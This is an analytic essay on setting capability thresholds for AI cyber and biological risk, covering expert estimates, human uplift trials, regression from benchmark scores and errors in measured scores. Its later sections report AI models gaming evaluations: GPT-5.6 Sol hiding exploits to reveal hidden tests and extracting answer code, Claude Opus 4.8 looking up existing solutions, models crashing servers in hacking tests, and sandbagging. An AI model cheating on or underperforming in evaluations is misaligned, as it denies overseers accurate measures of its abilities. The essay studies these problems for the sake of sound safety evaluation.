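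The result also depends heavily on the choice of evidence. Anterola and colleagues based a skilled criminal group's chance of success on the simulated attack, which gives 60% for Mythos Preview. Multiplying SaferAI's estimates for the individual steps gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues treat the sevenfold difference as an open question. It may arise partly because the step estimates they borrowed appear to be SaferAI's baseline for attackers without AI.

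For AI research, they measure the pace of progress instead of using expert judgement. Their measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The threshold is progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. Three months at that rate produces twelve months of extra progress, the same as doubling the rate for a year, which is how Anthropic words its own threshold. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview came after a period of progress at about 2.7 times the earlier rate, so it did not cross the threshold.

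### Estimates for biology

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and fell back to 0.4% if models also had safeguards and DNA orders were screened.

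These forecasts link only one test score, the virologists', to a level of risk. A developer with a risk limit of 1% a year could conclude that a model matching the virologists would exceed it. The developer couldn't tell what lower score would reach the limit, because the experts did not estimate the risk for weaker models. Asking them about four or five scores would have produced a curve like the one for malware.

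Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) presents a six-parameter model of bioterrorism for converting capability test results into risk estimates. The model comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anterola and colleagues adopt Righetti's idea that several barriers protect against an attack and that AI might lower more than one of them. If two necessary steps each have a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing both is 1%. Raising one step to 30% increases that chance to 3%, and raising both to 30% increases it to 9%.

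Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. They couldn't set a threshold because they found no test that covers all six stages, has outside validation and isn't saturated. Under the kind of threshold they describe, experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. A model would reach the threshold if the chance of a successful attack rose by more than a chosen factor, such as two, in at least a tenth of the simulated results.

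This rule is cautious because most of the simulated results could still be below the limit. The improvement would also have to come from the stages that currently stop attackers, which are obtaining materials, turning the agent into a weapon and delivering it. Matching experts on the Virology Capabilities Test wouldn't trigger the threshold, because models already do that.

### Objections to relying on experts

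People become good at estimating probabilities when they regularly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback, but experts who estimate the effect of AI on cybercrime mostly don't. Murray and colleagues concede that no verifiable data links a benchmark score to a change in risk, but argue that other high-risk industries also rely on expert estimates and that a structured procedure with several experts limits the effect of personal biases. Trials of real attackers would be better evidence, but they are expensive, sometimes impossible, and can cover only the models that exist today.

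This reply is a good argument for using experts when nothing better is available, but it doesn't show that their estimates are accurate. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between experts, so it doesn't correct an error they all share, such as assuming that puzzle-solving carries over to crime. The pilot's estimates are hard to check, even now that models solve nearly all of Cybench, because nobody knows what share of malware attempts succeed. Criminals don't publish their failures, and companies often keep quiet about attacks.

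Estimating risk is even harder in biology than in cybersecurity, where experts can at least start from records of past breaches. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are almost no records to use. Anterola and colleagues describe estimates for the stages of such an attack as structured expert opinion that no record of outcomes can confirm.

Experts may also anchor on what the researchers show them. In the malware pilot, everyone saw the 25% baseline and then the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Murray and colleagues list this as a limitation. Anchoring could explain much of Group B's slow climb from 26% to 38%. If the group's final estimate had been only slightly lower, at 34%, it would never have reached the 35% limit. Showing different experts the puzzles in different orders would be an easy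 way to measure the effect.

The larger study has a similar problem, because the experts who reviewed the baseline figures started from a finished model. The researchers suggest having several experts build their own models separately and then reconcile them, though this would cost more. They also suspect that showing people all the tasks at once led them to give estimates that always rise with difficulty. Claude sometimes gave a lower estimate for a task ranked as harder, which might be an error or might mean the researchers had ranked the tasks badly.

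The curves also leave out what defenders do. A model that can find a flaw in a company's software can help the company fix it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues did not include such improvements in defence because, they argue, attackers will probably adopt AI faster. They say others could extend the risk models to cover defence. Anterola and colleagues calculated that if better defences prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, their estimate of total harm would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion, still far above their $1 billion reference point.

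That answers the objection when the estimate is many times the limit, but not when the two are close, as in the malware example, where the developer tolerates a rise only from 25% to 35%. If defences improved enough to cut every estimate on the pooled curve by a fifth, the tolerated 35% would correspond to 43.75% on the original curve. The benchmark score that marks the limit would then rise from 38 minutes to about 202, although neither the benchmark nor the developer's tolerance had changed. A score derived this way therefore needs a date and a statement of the defences the experts assumed.

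## Testing indicators against trials with human participants

Experts estimate how much a model helps attackers, and researchers can partly measure this in uplift trials. If an indicator is right, the trial results should agree with it.

To validate an indicator, trials must show that models with higher scores give people more uplift and that the score predicts how much. A test could meet the first condition and still be useless for setting an indicator. Suppose a model that scores 30% makes people 1.1 times as likely to succeed and a model that scores 90% makes them 1.2 times as likely. Uplift rises with the score, but no score on this test corresponds to a dangerous amount of uplift.

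### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as strokes. Regulators accept lower blood pressure as evidence that a new drug works because trials of many earlier drugs showed that lowering it prevented strokes.

An indicator needs more than a plausible link to the outcome it stands for. In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the beats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

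The irregular beats did predict which patients would die, but doctors had not checked whether a drug that reduced the beats would also reduce deaths. AI developers could make a similar mistake with quiz scores if models with higher scores don't make their users more capable. To validate a surrogate, statisticians compare many trials and check whether the drugs with the largest effect on the surrogate also have the largest effect on the outcome. For AI, this would take trials of many models, with a benchmark score and a measured uplift for each.

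Even the best AI trial measures success at a harmless substitute task, whereas heart specialists can count deaths. The trial can show that a quiz predicts success at harmless laboratory work, but someone still has to judge how closely that work resembles the dangerous kind.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the most realistic trial so far, which Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues at the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The first group, of 76, had the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

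The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, with goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

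Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The group with models did slightly worse (a ratio of 0.79), but nine successes are too few for the difference to mean much. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio. (A simpler textbook method gives 0.22 to 2.83.) The result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to below 2% or raising it to 17%. It excludes a fivefold increase under these conditions, but it can't distinguish between models that have no effect and models that double a novice's chances.

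The trial had so little power because the tasks were harder than anyone expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. A separate panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The panel's predicted ratio of 2.25 is within the confidence interval, but both of its predicted rates were much too high. Researchers have rarely been able to check expert estimates of uplift against a result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

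Other measures from the trial suggest that the models helped. On the cell culture task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

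The benefit also varied by task. The models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. A score averaged over many biology topics would hide this difference.

The models in this trial are now old, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of a model released in 2026, though Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running such trials for its more capable models.

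### The same generation of models on written tests

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on computer-based biology tasks with many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people without a science background answered most of the quiz questions, alternating between using the models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds attempted longer coding tasks, usually one each.

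Their overall figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. In terms of plain accuracy, models took novices from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The results for individual tests varied:

| Test | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
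| One coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Long-Form Virology is the exception, probably because Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that describes the method the task depends on. People without models did as well as people with them. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. Uplift therefore depends on how good the alternative is as well as on the model, so a model could give less uplift after somebody published a clear guide.

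Models of the same generation made novices about five times as accurate on the VCT but had no clear effect on whether novices finished the laboratory work. The upper end of the laboratory interval, 2.62, is about half the ratio on the VCT. The two trials used different people and different tasks, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, a developer who used the VCT result to forecast uplift in the laboratory would have greatly overestimated it.

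Zhang and colleagues also measured people using models, so the gap isn't only due to testing models on their own. Novices in their study could get correct written answers from the models, but novices in Hong's trial were apparently less able to turn such answers into working experiments.

### Attack plans and the fivefold threshold

In other trials, volunteers write a plan for an attack and experts grade it. This covers more of the process than a quiz does and costs far less than a laboratory trial. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public trials. It expresses the results as U, performance with the model divided by performance without it, so a U of 1 means no uplift.

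The early trials found almost no effect. In OpenAI's 2024 study, 100 participants split into groups of 25 did research tasks relevant to creating a biological threat, and U was 1.15. RAND, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan biological attacks with models from the summer of 2023, and U was 0.94. Neither result was statistically significant, and both studies were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

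Anthropic has since run similar trials on several of its models:

| Trial | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack planning, early 2025 | 2.1 | | | |
| Attack planning, May 2025 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | |
| Reconstructing a virus, November 2025 | 1.32 | | 1.82 | 1.97 |

In both trials with more than one model, the more capable models gave more uplift. This is probably the best public evidence for the first half of validation. The evidence for the second half is poor, because the size of the uplift depends so much on the trial. Sonnet 3.7 had a U of 2.1 in one planning trial and 1.5 in the next. Opus 4's U fell from 2.5 to 1.82 when the task changed, which is more than the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 on the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues could not find the number of participants for any of these three trials, so it's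 hard to tell how much of the variation is chance.

Anthropic had set the threshold for "significant additional risk" in the May 2025 planning trial at a fivefold uplift. Epoch AI pointed out that the group without the model had scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift is fourfold, and even a model that gave everyone a perfect plan would not reach the threshold. Epoch AI allowed that the scale might go above 100%, but Anthropic had not published its range.

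The problem comes from measuring uplift as a ratio of scores. If the scale does stop at 100%, an uplift of 2.5 means that people with Opus 4 scored about 63%, which is half of the possible improvement. Measured as a ratio of odds, going from 25% to 62.5% is exactly a fivefold increase. The same result is well below the threshold or right at it, depending on how one measures uplift. On the VCT, novices passed a fivefold threshold while still getting nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong, because they started at only 5%.

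Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the simple ratio because it is easy to understand and works across different tasks. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model provides a new capability. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help when the control group scores 25%. A developer that publishes an uplift threshold should also publish the control group's score and the maximum score. Readers also need to know what the uplift means in practice. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift on its evaluation translated into the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

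### Amazon's trial of four kinds of weapon

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger planning trial, in which 527 volunteers wrote attack plans with or without an unreleased model that Amazon was testing. The plans covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. For the first three, volunteers had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject.

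One group planned with a search engine and another with the model. A third group wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model on a second day. Amazon could therefore measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch separately from how much it helped them improve one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which involved the model.

Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift before collecting data. At least one measure of plan quality had to show a statistically significant rise of a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this definition, and biology showed the least uplift. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had produced the uplift and updated its content filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

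The specialists also judged the model's instructions to be as good as an expert teacher's for 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans improved materially. A test of how well the model explains things would have given the two subjects almost identical scores despite this difference. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers have to evaluate each domain separately, since general benchmarks alone can't predict where uplift will appear.

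The three domains with "no material uplift" may still have had some uplift, because the definition is demanding and Gupta and colleagues used a statistical correction (Bonferroni) that requires stronger evidence for each measure when there are many of them. Vaccaro and colleagues argue against strict corrections in this field because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They recommend reporting corrected and uncorrected results together. They also recommend choosing a level of uplift that matters and testing whether the true effect is below it, instead of treating a non-significant difference as evidence of safety.

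The trials of the newest models have been much weaker. Reflection AI concluded from its 20-person planning trial that neither of the two 2026 models it tested offers novices material uplift. It acknowledged that the sample was small, that one result was a major outlier and that the study covered only one pathogen. Refusals may also have lowered the scores.

### Cyberattacks

There is less evidence about uplift in cyberattacks, even though hacking trials need no laboratory and computers can score them automatically. Vaccaro and colleagues list a trial by Meta in which 62 volunteers from inside the company attempted hacking challenges in two stages, one with a model and one without. Meta found no significant uplift. Having each person take part in both stages controls for differences in skill between people, but practice gained in one stage could affect the other.

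*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studies an in-person hacking competition where participants used AI. People who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while people with intermediate hacking skills who were new to AI solved few challenges. These skills weren't randomly assigned, so the AI experts may have been better at solving problems in general. If the pattern is real, though, the same model gives some attackers much more uplift than others. That would support the group in SaferAI's malware pilot who doubted that most criminals could use a model well, at least until they learn how.

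The competition compared kinds of users, so it doesn't provide an uplift figure to pair with a benchmark score. Randomised trials of attackers with and without models seem to be very rare in cybersecurity. Such trials would measure how much models help attackers, which the cyber thresholds derived by SaferAI and others take from expert estimates.

### Uplift beside benchmark scores

Putting the trials next to the scores of the models they used shows how few usable pairs there are.

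| Trial | Benchmark score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024), written research tasks | GPT-4: 60–75% on WMDP | 1.15, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues, VCT questions | o3, one of several models: 43.8% on the VCT | 5.4 |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | o3, one of several models: 43.8% on the VCT | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Reflection AI, planning | Beam: 52% on text-only VCT questions | Unknown, as every participant had a model |

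The GPT-4 scores come from Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which presents them alongside the finding that a range of models gave no significant uplift compared with internet access. WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, may seem the best candidate for an indicator based on this finding, because if models that answer 60–75% of its questions correctly give no significant uplift, a dangerous model should presumably score higher.

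That inference is weak. It combines GPT-4's score with a finding about a wider range of models, and the early trials were too small to rule out moderate uplift. More importantly, models have since scored above 75% without becoming obviously dangerous. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores on WMDP's biology section of 78% for Code World Model and 83% for Qwen3-Coder, both built for programming, and 86% for each of two general open models.

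Epoch AI already considered WMDP largely saturated in June 2025, the month that Hong's laboratory trial began. The models in that trial had nearly reached the maximum WMDP score, but they still didn't clearly help novices finish the work. An indicator for much greater uplift would have to fit into the last few points of the scale. Mistakes in the answer key could affect scores there as much as differences between models, so WMDP probably can't support such an indicator.

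The laboratory result suggests that a VCT score of about 44% doesn't correspond to a fivefold uplift in laboratory work, so an indicator for that much uplift should probably be higher. But this is a single comparison, the participants used several models at once, and the result doesn't show whether the indicator should be 55% or 95%.

Researchers can also easily match a score with the wrong trial. Anterola and colleagues list a biology score of about 30% for GPT-4o and, in the same row, RAND's finding of no significant uplift. But RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the row pairs a newer model's score with an older model's uplift. Anyone who used the row to set an indicator would seem to have evidence that a model scoring 30% is harmless, although nobody had tested such a model for uplift.

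### Predicting uplift from scores

Human trials can take months, and developers release models more often than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the trials that exist to predict the uplift of models that haven't had one. Their formula is a linear regression:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio from a trial, and each BM is the model's score on a different benchmark. Researchers estimate the β coefficients from past trials. Each β is the change in predicted uplift when the score on its benchmark rises by one point and the other scores stay the same. The formula would also need a constant, since a model that scores zero on every benchmark should have a U of about 1.

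A developer could then run the benchmarks on a minor new version of a model and calculate its predicted uplift within a day. It would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a set limit. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest separate sets of benchmarks for each kind of risk, such as graduate-level biology exams for biological weapons and exploit-writing challenges for cyberattacks. They also hope the method would reward people for creating benchmarks that predict uplift well.

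Suppose, using invented numbers, that four models scored 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a single benchmark, and trials measured their uplift (U) as 1.1, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.1. The best-fitting line is U = 0.34 + 0.036 × score. If the developer regards an uplift of 3 as dangerous, the indicator would be a score of 74, where the line reaches that uplift.

The estimate of 74 is poor, even though the four points lie very close to the line (the correlation is 0.98). The 95% confidence interval for the score at which average uplift reaches 3 starts at 57 and extends past 100, so the data don't show that the test can detect a dangerous model. With only four trials, a small error in the slope becomes a large one when we extend the line to a score that no tested model has had. The calculation also treats each measured uplift as exact, whereas a real trial might give a range like Hong's 0.24 to 2.62.

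Since an indicator in METR's sense is the score expected of a dangerous model, researchers should, strictly speaking, predict scores from uplift rather than uplift from scores. In this example, that changes the answer only from 74 to 72. The difference is larger when scores and uplift are less closely related.

The data for a real regression barely exist. Vaccaro and colleagues' review contains nine uplift ratios from five studies, which used different tasks and grading. A fair regression would give each study its own constant, because some tasks are easier for a model to help with. A study of a single model then provides no information about the slope. That leaves Anthropic's two trials. Each tested three models, but both included Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, so together they cover four models from one company. Researchers would need to repeat a standard trial with models from several developers,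 including weak models, and obtain benchmark scores for the exact versions that participants used.

Adding more benchmarks doesn't make up for having few trials. Each benchmark adds a coefficient to estimate, and benchmark scores tend to rise together. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty about each coefficient is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were unrelated. The regression might, by chance, put all the weight on one benchmark and none on the other. This does little harm as long as the two scores keep rising together. But a developer that trains a model heavily on biology could raise one score without the other, and the predicted uplift would then depend on which benchmark had the weight.

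As benchmark scores have risen, people have also become more used to chatbots, and the products have gained tools such as web search and image input. A regression on benchmark scores alone would attribute all of the resulting uplift to the scores.

Developers most need predictions for stronger models, but these are also the least reliable. A straight line assumes that each extra point on a test adds the same uplift. But when a task is a chain of necessary steps, a model's help may have little effect until it can handle the last difficult step, and then uplift may rise suddenly. In Hong's trial that step might have been assembling DNA. A regression on earlier models would not predict the rise, because none of them could handle that step. The line can also predict impossible values, such as an uplift of 5 on a task where 25% of the control group succeeded, which limits uplift to 4.

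Vaccaro and colleagues also propose testing whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on a more dangerous one. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25. At that level, uplift on the safe task would account for only about 6% of the variation between models in uplift on the dangerous one. That might justify further research on a proxy, but not a decision to release a model. They describe their scheme as an example whose details need testing, but nobody can collect the data to test it for the most dangerous tasks.

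### How volunteers differ from attackers

Even a perfect prediction of trial results would only predict what volunteers do. Epoch AI notes that laboratory trials can overestimate uplift if the task is too easy or the laboratory comes ready-made, and underestimate it if attackers have more time and determination than the participants. Hong's trial has several differences of both kinds:

| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on measured uplift |
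|---|---|
| Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and its materials | Too high if models can't help people obtain these, too low if they can |
| The tasks were separate, partly simplified and used a harmless virus | Probably too high |
| People without models couldn't ask anyone for help | Too high |
| The models had no safety classifiers | Too high for models that attackers can use only with safeguards |
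| Participants had eight weeks and couldn't study at home | Probably too low |
| Participants worked for hourly pay and a completion bonus | Probably too low |
| Most participants had limited practice in using models | Probably too low |
| Most participants were university students | Unclear |

An attacker with more time and determination would do better even without a model, so these raise the ratio only if models help persistent people more than others. Hong's data give some reason to think they do. People with models didn't finish more often, but they got further through the steps, and some might have finished with another two months.

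Practice with models may matter less than one would expect. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph to them. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Either heavy use doesn't help much, or struggling participants asked the most questions, which would hide a real benefit.

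Zhang and colleagues' written trial also has a motivation problem. Most of the quiz participants were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to keep working on a hard question. Deferring more to the models was associated with better scores, so an attacker who copied the models' answers might have beaten many of these participants on the quizzes. In a laboratory, an attacker who did the same would follow the models' wrong DNA sequences as readily as the right ones.

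Trials also report average effects, but the danger may come from a few unusually able people. Hong and colleagues found no group of participants that models helped much more than others, but they could check this only for cell culture, because too few people completed the harder tasks. If models tripled the chances of success for the most capable 5% of novices and made no difference to the rest, a trial with 77 people in a group would almost certainly miss the effect, because only about four of them would be in that 5%.

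## Errors in the score the model receives

Trials and expert estimates can help a developer place an indicator, but even a well-placed indicator misleads if the model's own score is wrong. In the invented example, dangerous models average 70, harmless ones average 45, and the early warning threshold is 53.6. A score of 50 is below the early warning threshold and lowers the chance that the model has crossed the danger threshold from a prior of 20% to 4%. But if the testers missed ten points of the model's ability, it should have scored 60, and the chance is 32%.

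### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation makes scores too low, sometimes by much more than ten points. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's testing on a subset of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks, but METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the same model on the same subset. The next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's testing, so the gap between the two testing teams was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain the difference.

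Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. Extra attempts can easily have an effect this large, since a model with a 15% chance of completing a task has a 73% chance of completing it at least once in eight independent attempts.

The higher figure is the relevant one if users can tell which attempt worked. Hackers usually can, because they can see whether an exploit got them into the system. A novice with eight different laboratory protocols may have no way to pick the right one, so a single-attempt score is probably a better guide to how much the model would help them.

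Refusals also lower scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, on a 60-question test of tacit knowledge about biological threats, which has an indicative threshold of 80%. GPT-5.4 scored 65% if refusals and evasive answers counted as wrong and 83.8% if they counted as right, so whether it crossed the threshold depended on the scoring rule. If it would have answered the refused questions as accurately as the others, it would have scored about 80%. Testers can avoid this problem by using a version of the model that almost never refuses, as OpenAI's framework recommends.

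The harness, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results, can matter just as much. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re studied Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks. Switching the same OpenAI model from the Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the model seems to have run out of time in Terminus 2 rather than lacked the ability.

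The computing resources available during a test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that one Claude model scored six points higher on Terminal-Bench with unlimited resources than with strict limits, on the same tasks and with the same harness. Extra resources mainly prevented crashes, up to about three times the recommended amount. Beyond that, they made the test easier by letting the model use methods that need a lot of memory.

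OpenAI tries to match what a determined attacker could get from a model, so it tests with the strongest settings and the best harnesses available. It still treats the result as a lower bound because these techniques keep improving, and later users may have prompts and tools that didn't exist during testing. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI adds that further training or longer runs could bring out more ability.

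Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, also makes scores too low, and OpenAI's fallback for it is a cautious upper bound. Cheating and faulty questions can make a score too high, so readers can't treat it as a minimum without checking for them.

### Cheating

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task doesn't allow, to get a better result. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected cheating on its software tasks at a higher rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer.

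METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
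| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, and long tasks best show where a strong model starts to fail. The longest tasks take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so the two higher estimates are also extrapolations. A danger threshold of 40 hours on these tasks would be well above the first estimate and well below the other two.

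METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

Counting cheating as failure can make a dangerous model look safe, because a model that cheats on a task might also be able to solve it honestly. Jain's figures in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* show how large this error can be. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are changes that programmers have already made to real software. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of them, but in 63% of its successful runs it had looked up the existing solution online or in the project's history.

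Counting those runs as failures would leave a score of 32%. When Jain removed the project history and blocked most internet access, the model scored 73.0%. Counting the cheating as success therefore overstated the model's ability by about 14 points, and counting it as failure would have understated it by about 41. The 14-point estimate may be a little too high, since blocking the internet could also have removed legitimate help.

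Jain works for Cursor, which sells a competing model, but that model did worse, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.8, lost less than a point. A developer therefore can't measure how much cheating raises one model's score and subtract the same amount from the next model's.

The problem was much smaller in US government tests. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs for Cybench, the hacking test that SaferAI used in its malware pilot. On an internal version of another hacking test, CVE-Bench, models did so in at least 4.8% of logs, by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

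In hacking tests, cheating can be evidence of the ability that testers are looking for. A model that exploits a test environment has found and used a weakness in a computer system, even if it hasn't done the task. Developers should therefore report such runs separately instead of deleting them.

Efforts to avoid underestimating a model can also lead it to cheat more. Jain found that models tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. OpenAI likewise suspects that Sol behaves as it does partly because it was trained to be more persistent. Testers who push a model harder may see more of its ability but also get more results that they can't interpret.

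### Faulty and leaked test items

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older coding test that had become contaminated. A test is contaminated when models have had access to its questions or answers, often because these were in their training data. Contamination makes scores too high.

OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then checked in two ways. The first check, in which AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). The second, in which five software engineers reviewed each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the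 benchmark's tasks are broken.

Some tests lower scores by requiring details that the instructions don't mention, so correct solutions fail. Others raise scores by checking too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this second group, and the engineers put 9.4%.

That leaves 23% to 25% of tasks with faults that mostly cause correct solutions to fail. If models failed all of these, the highest possible score would be about 76%. The best models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some of these tasks, perhaps by guessing well or finding leaked answers. If a developer published an indicator of 85% on such a test, even a very dangerous model might be unable to reach it without using leaked answers.

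Repairing a benchmark can also make an existing threshold wrong. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 combinations of model and harness, but hardly changed their ranking (rank correlation 0.958). Comparisons between models on the old version therefore probably still hold, but a threshold set on it would be too low for the repaired version. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, which removes saturated tasks and changes the time and memory limits, so an indicator for this test needs to specify the version.

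Safety tests can have the same defects. OpenAI dropped one of its tests for AI self-improvement before releasing GPT-5.6, partly because some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

### Sampling error

A score on a small test is partly luck, even if the questions are sound and the testers elicit the model well. For a test of n independent questions on which a model gets a proportion p right, the standard error is roughly:

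√(p(1 − p) / n)

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA with 108 questions. The standard error is √(0.435 × 0.565 / 108), or 4.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval (about 1.96 standard errors on either side) runs from 34% to 53%. OpenAI's indicative threshold is 54%, just above this interval, so the model is probably below the threshold. With the same score on 60 questions, the result would be inconclusive because the interval, 31% to 56%, would include the threshold.

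The threshold also has sampling error, because it is the 80th-percentile score from only 19 scientists. A different 19 might have produced a noticeably different threshold.

Sampling error can make a score too high or too low, and halving it takes four times as many questions. Running the same questions again averages out some of the random variation in the model's answers, but not the error that comes from which questions the testers chose. Adding questions doesn't correct the error from weak elicitation, such as testing the model in a bad harness.

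### Setting a safety margin

METR's template requires developers to show, with a safety margin, that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. METR (2025), in its draft for the European code, bases margins on "uncertainty levels". A developer can calculate a margin on this basis by correcting for the average error and then allowing for uncertainty about that average.

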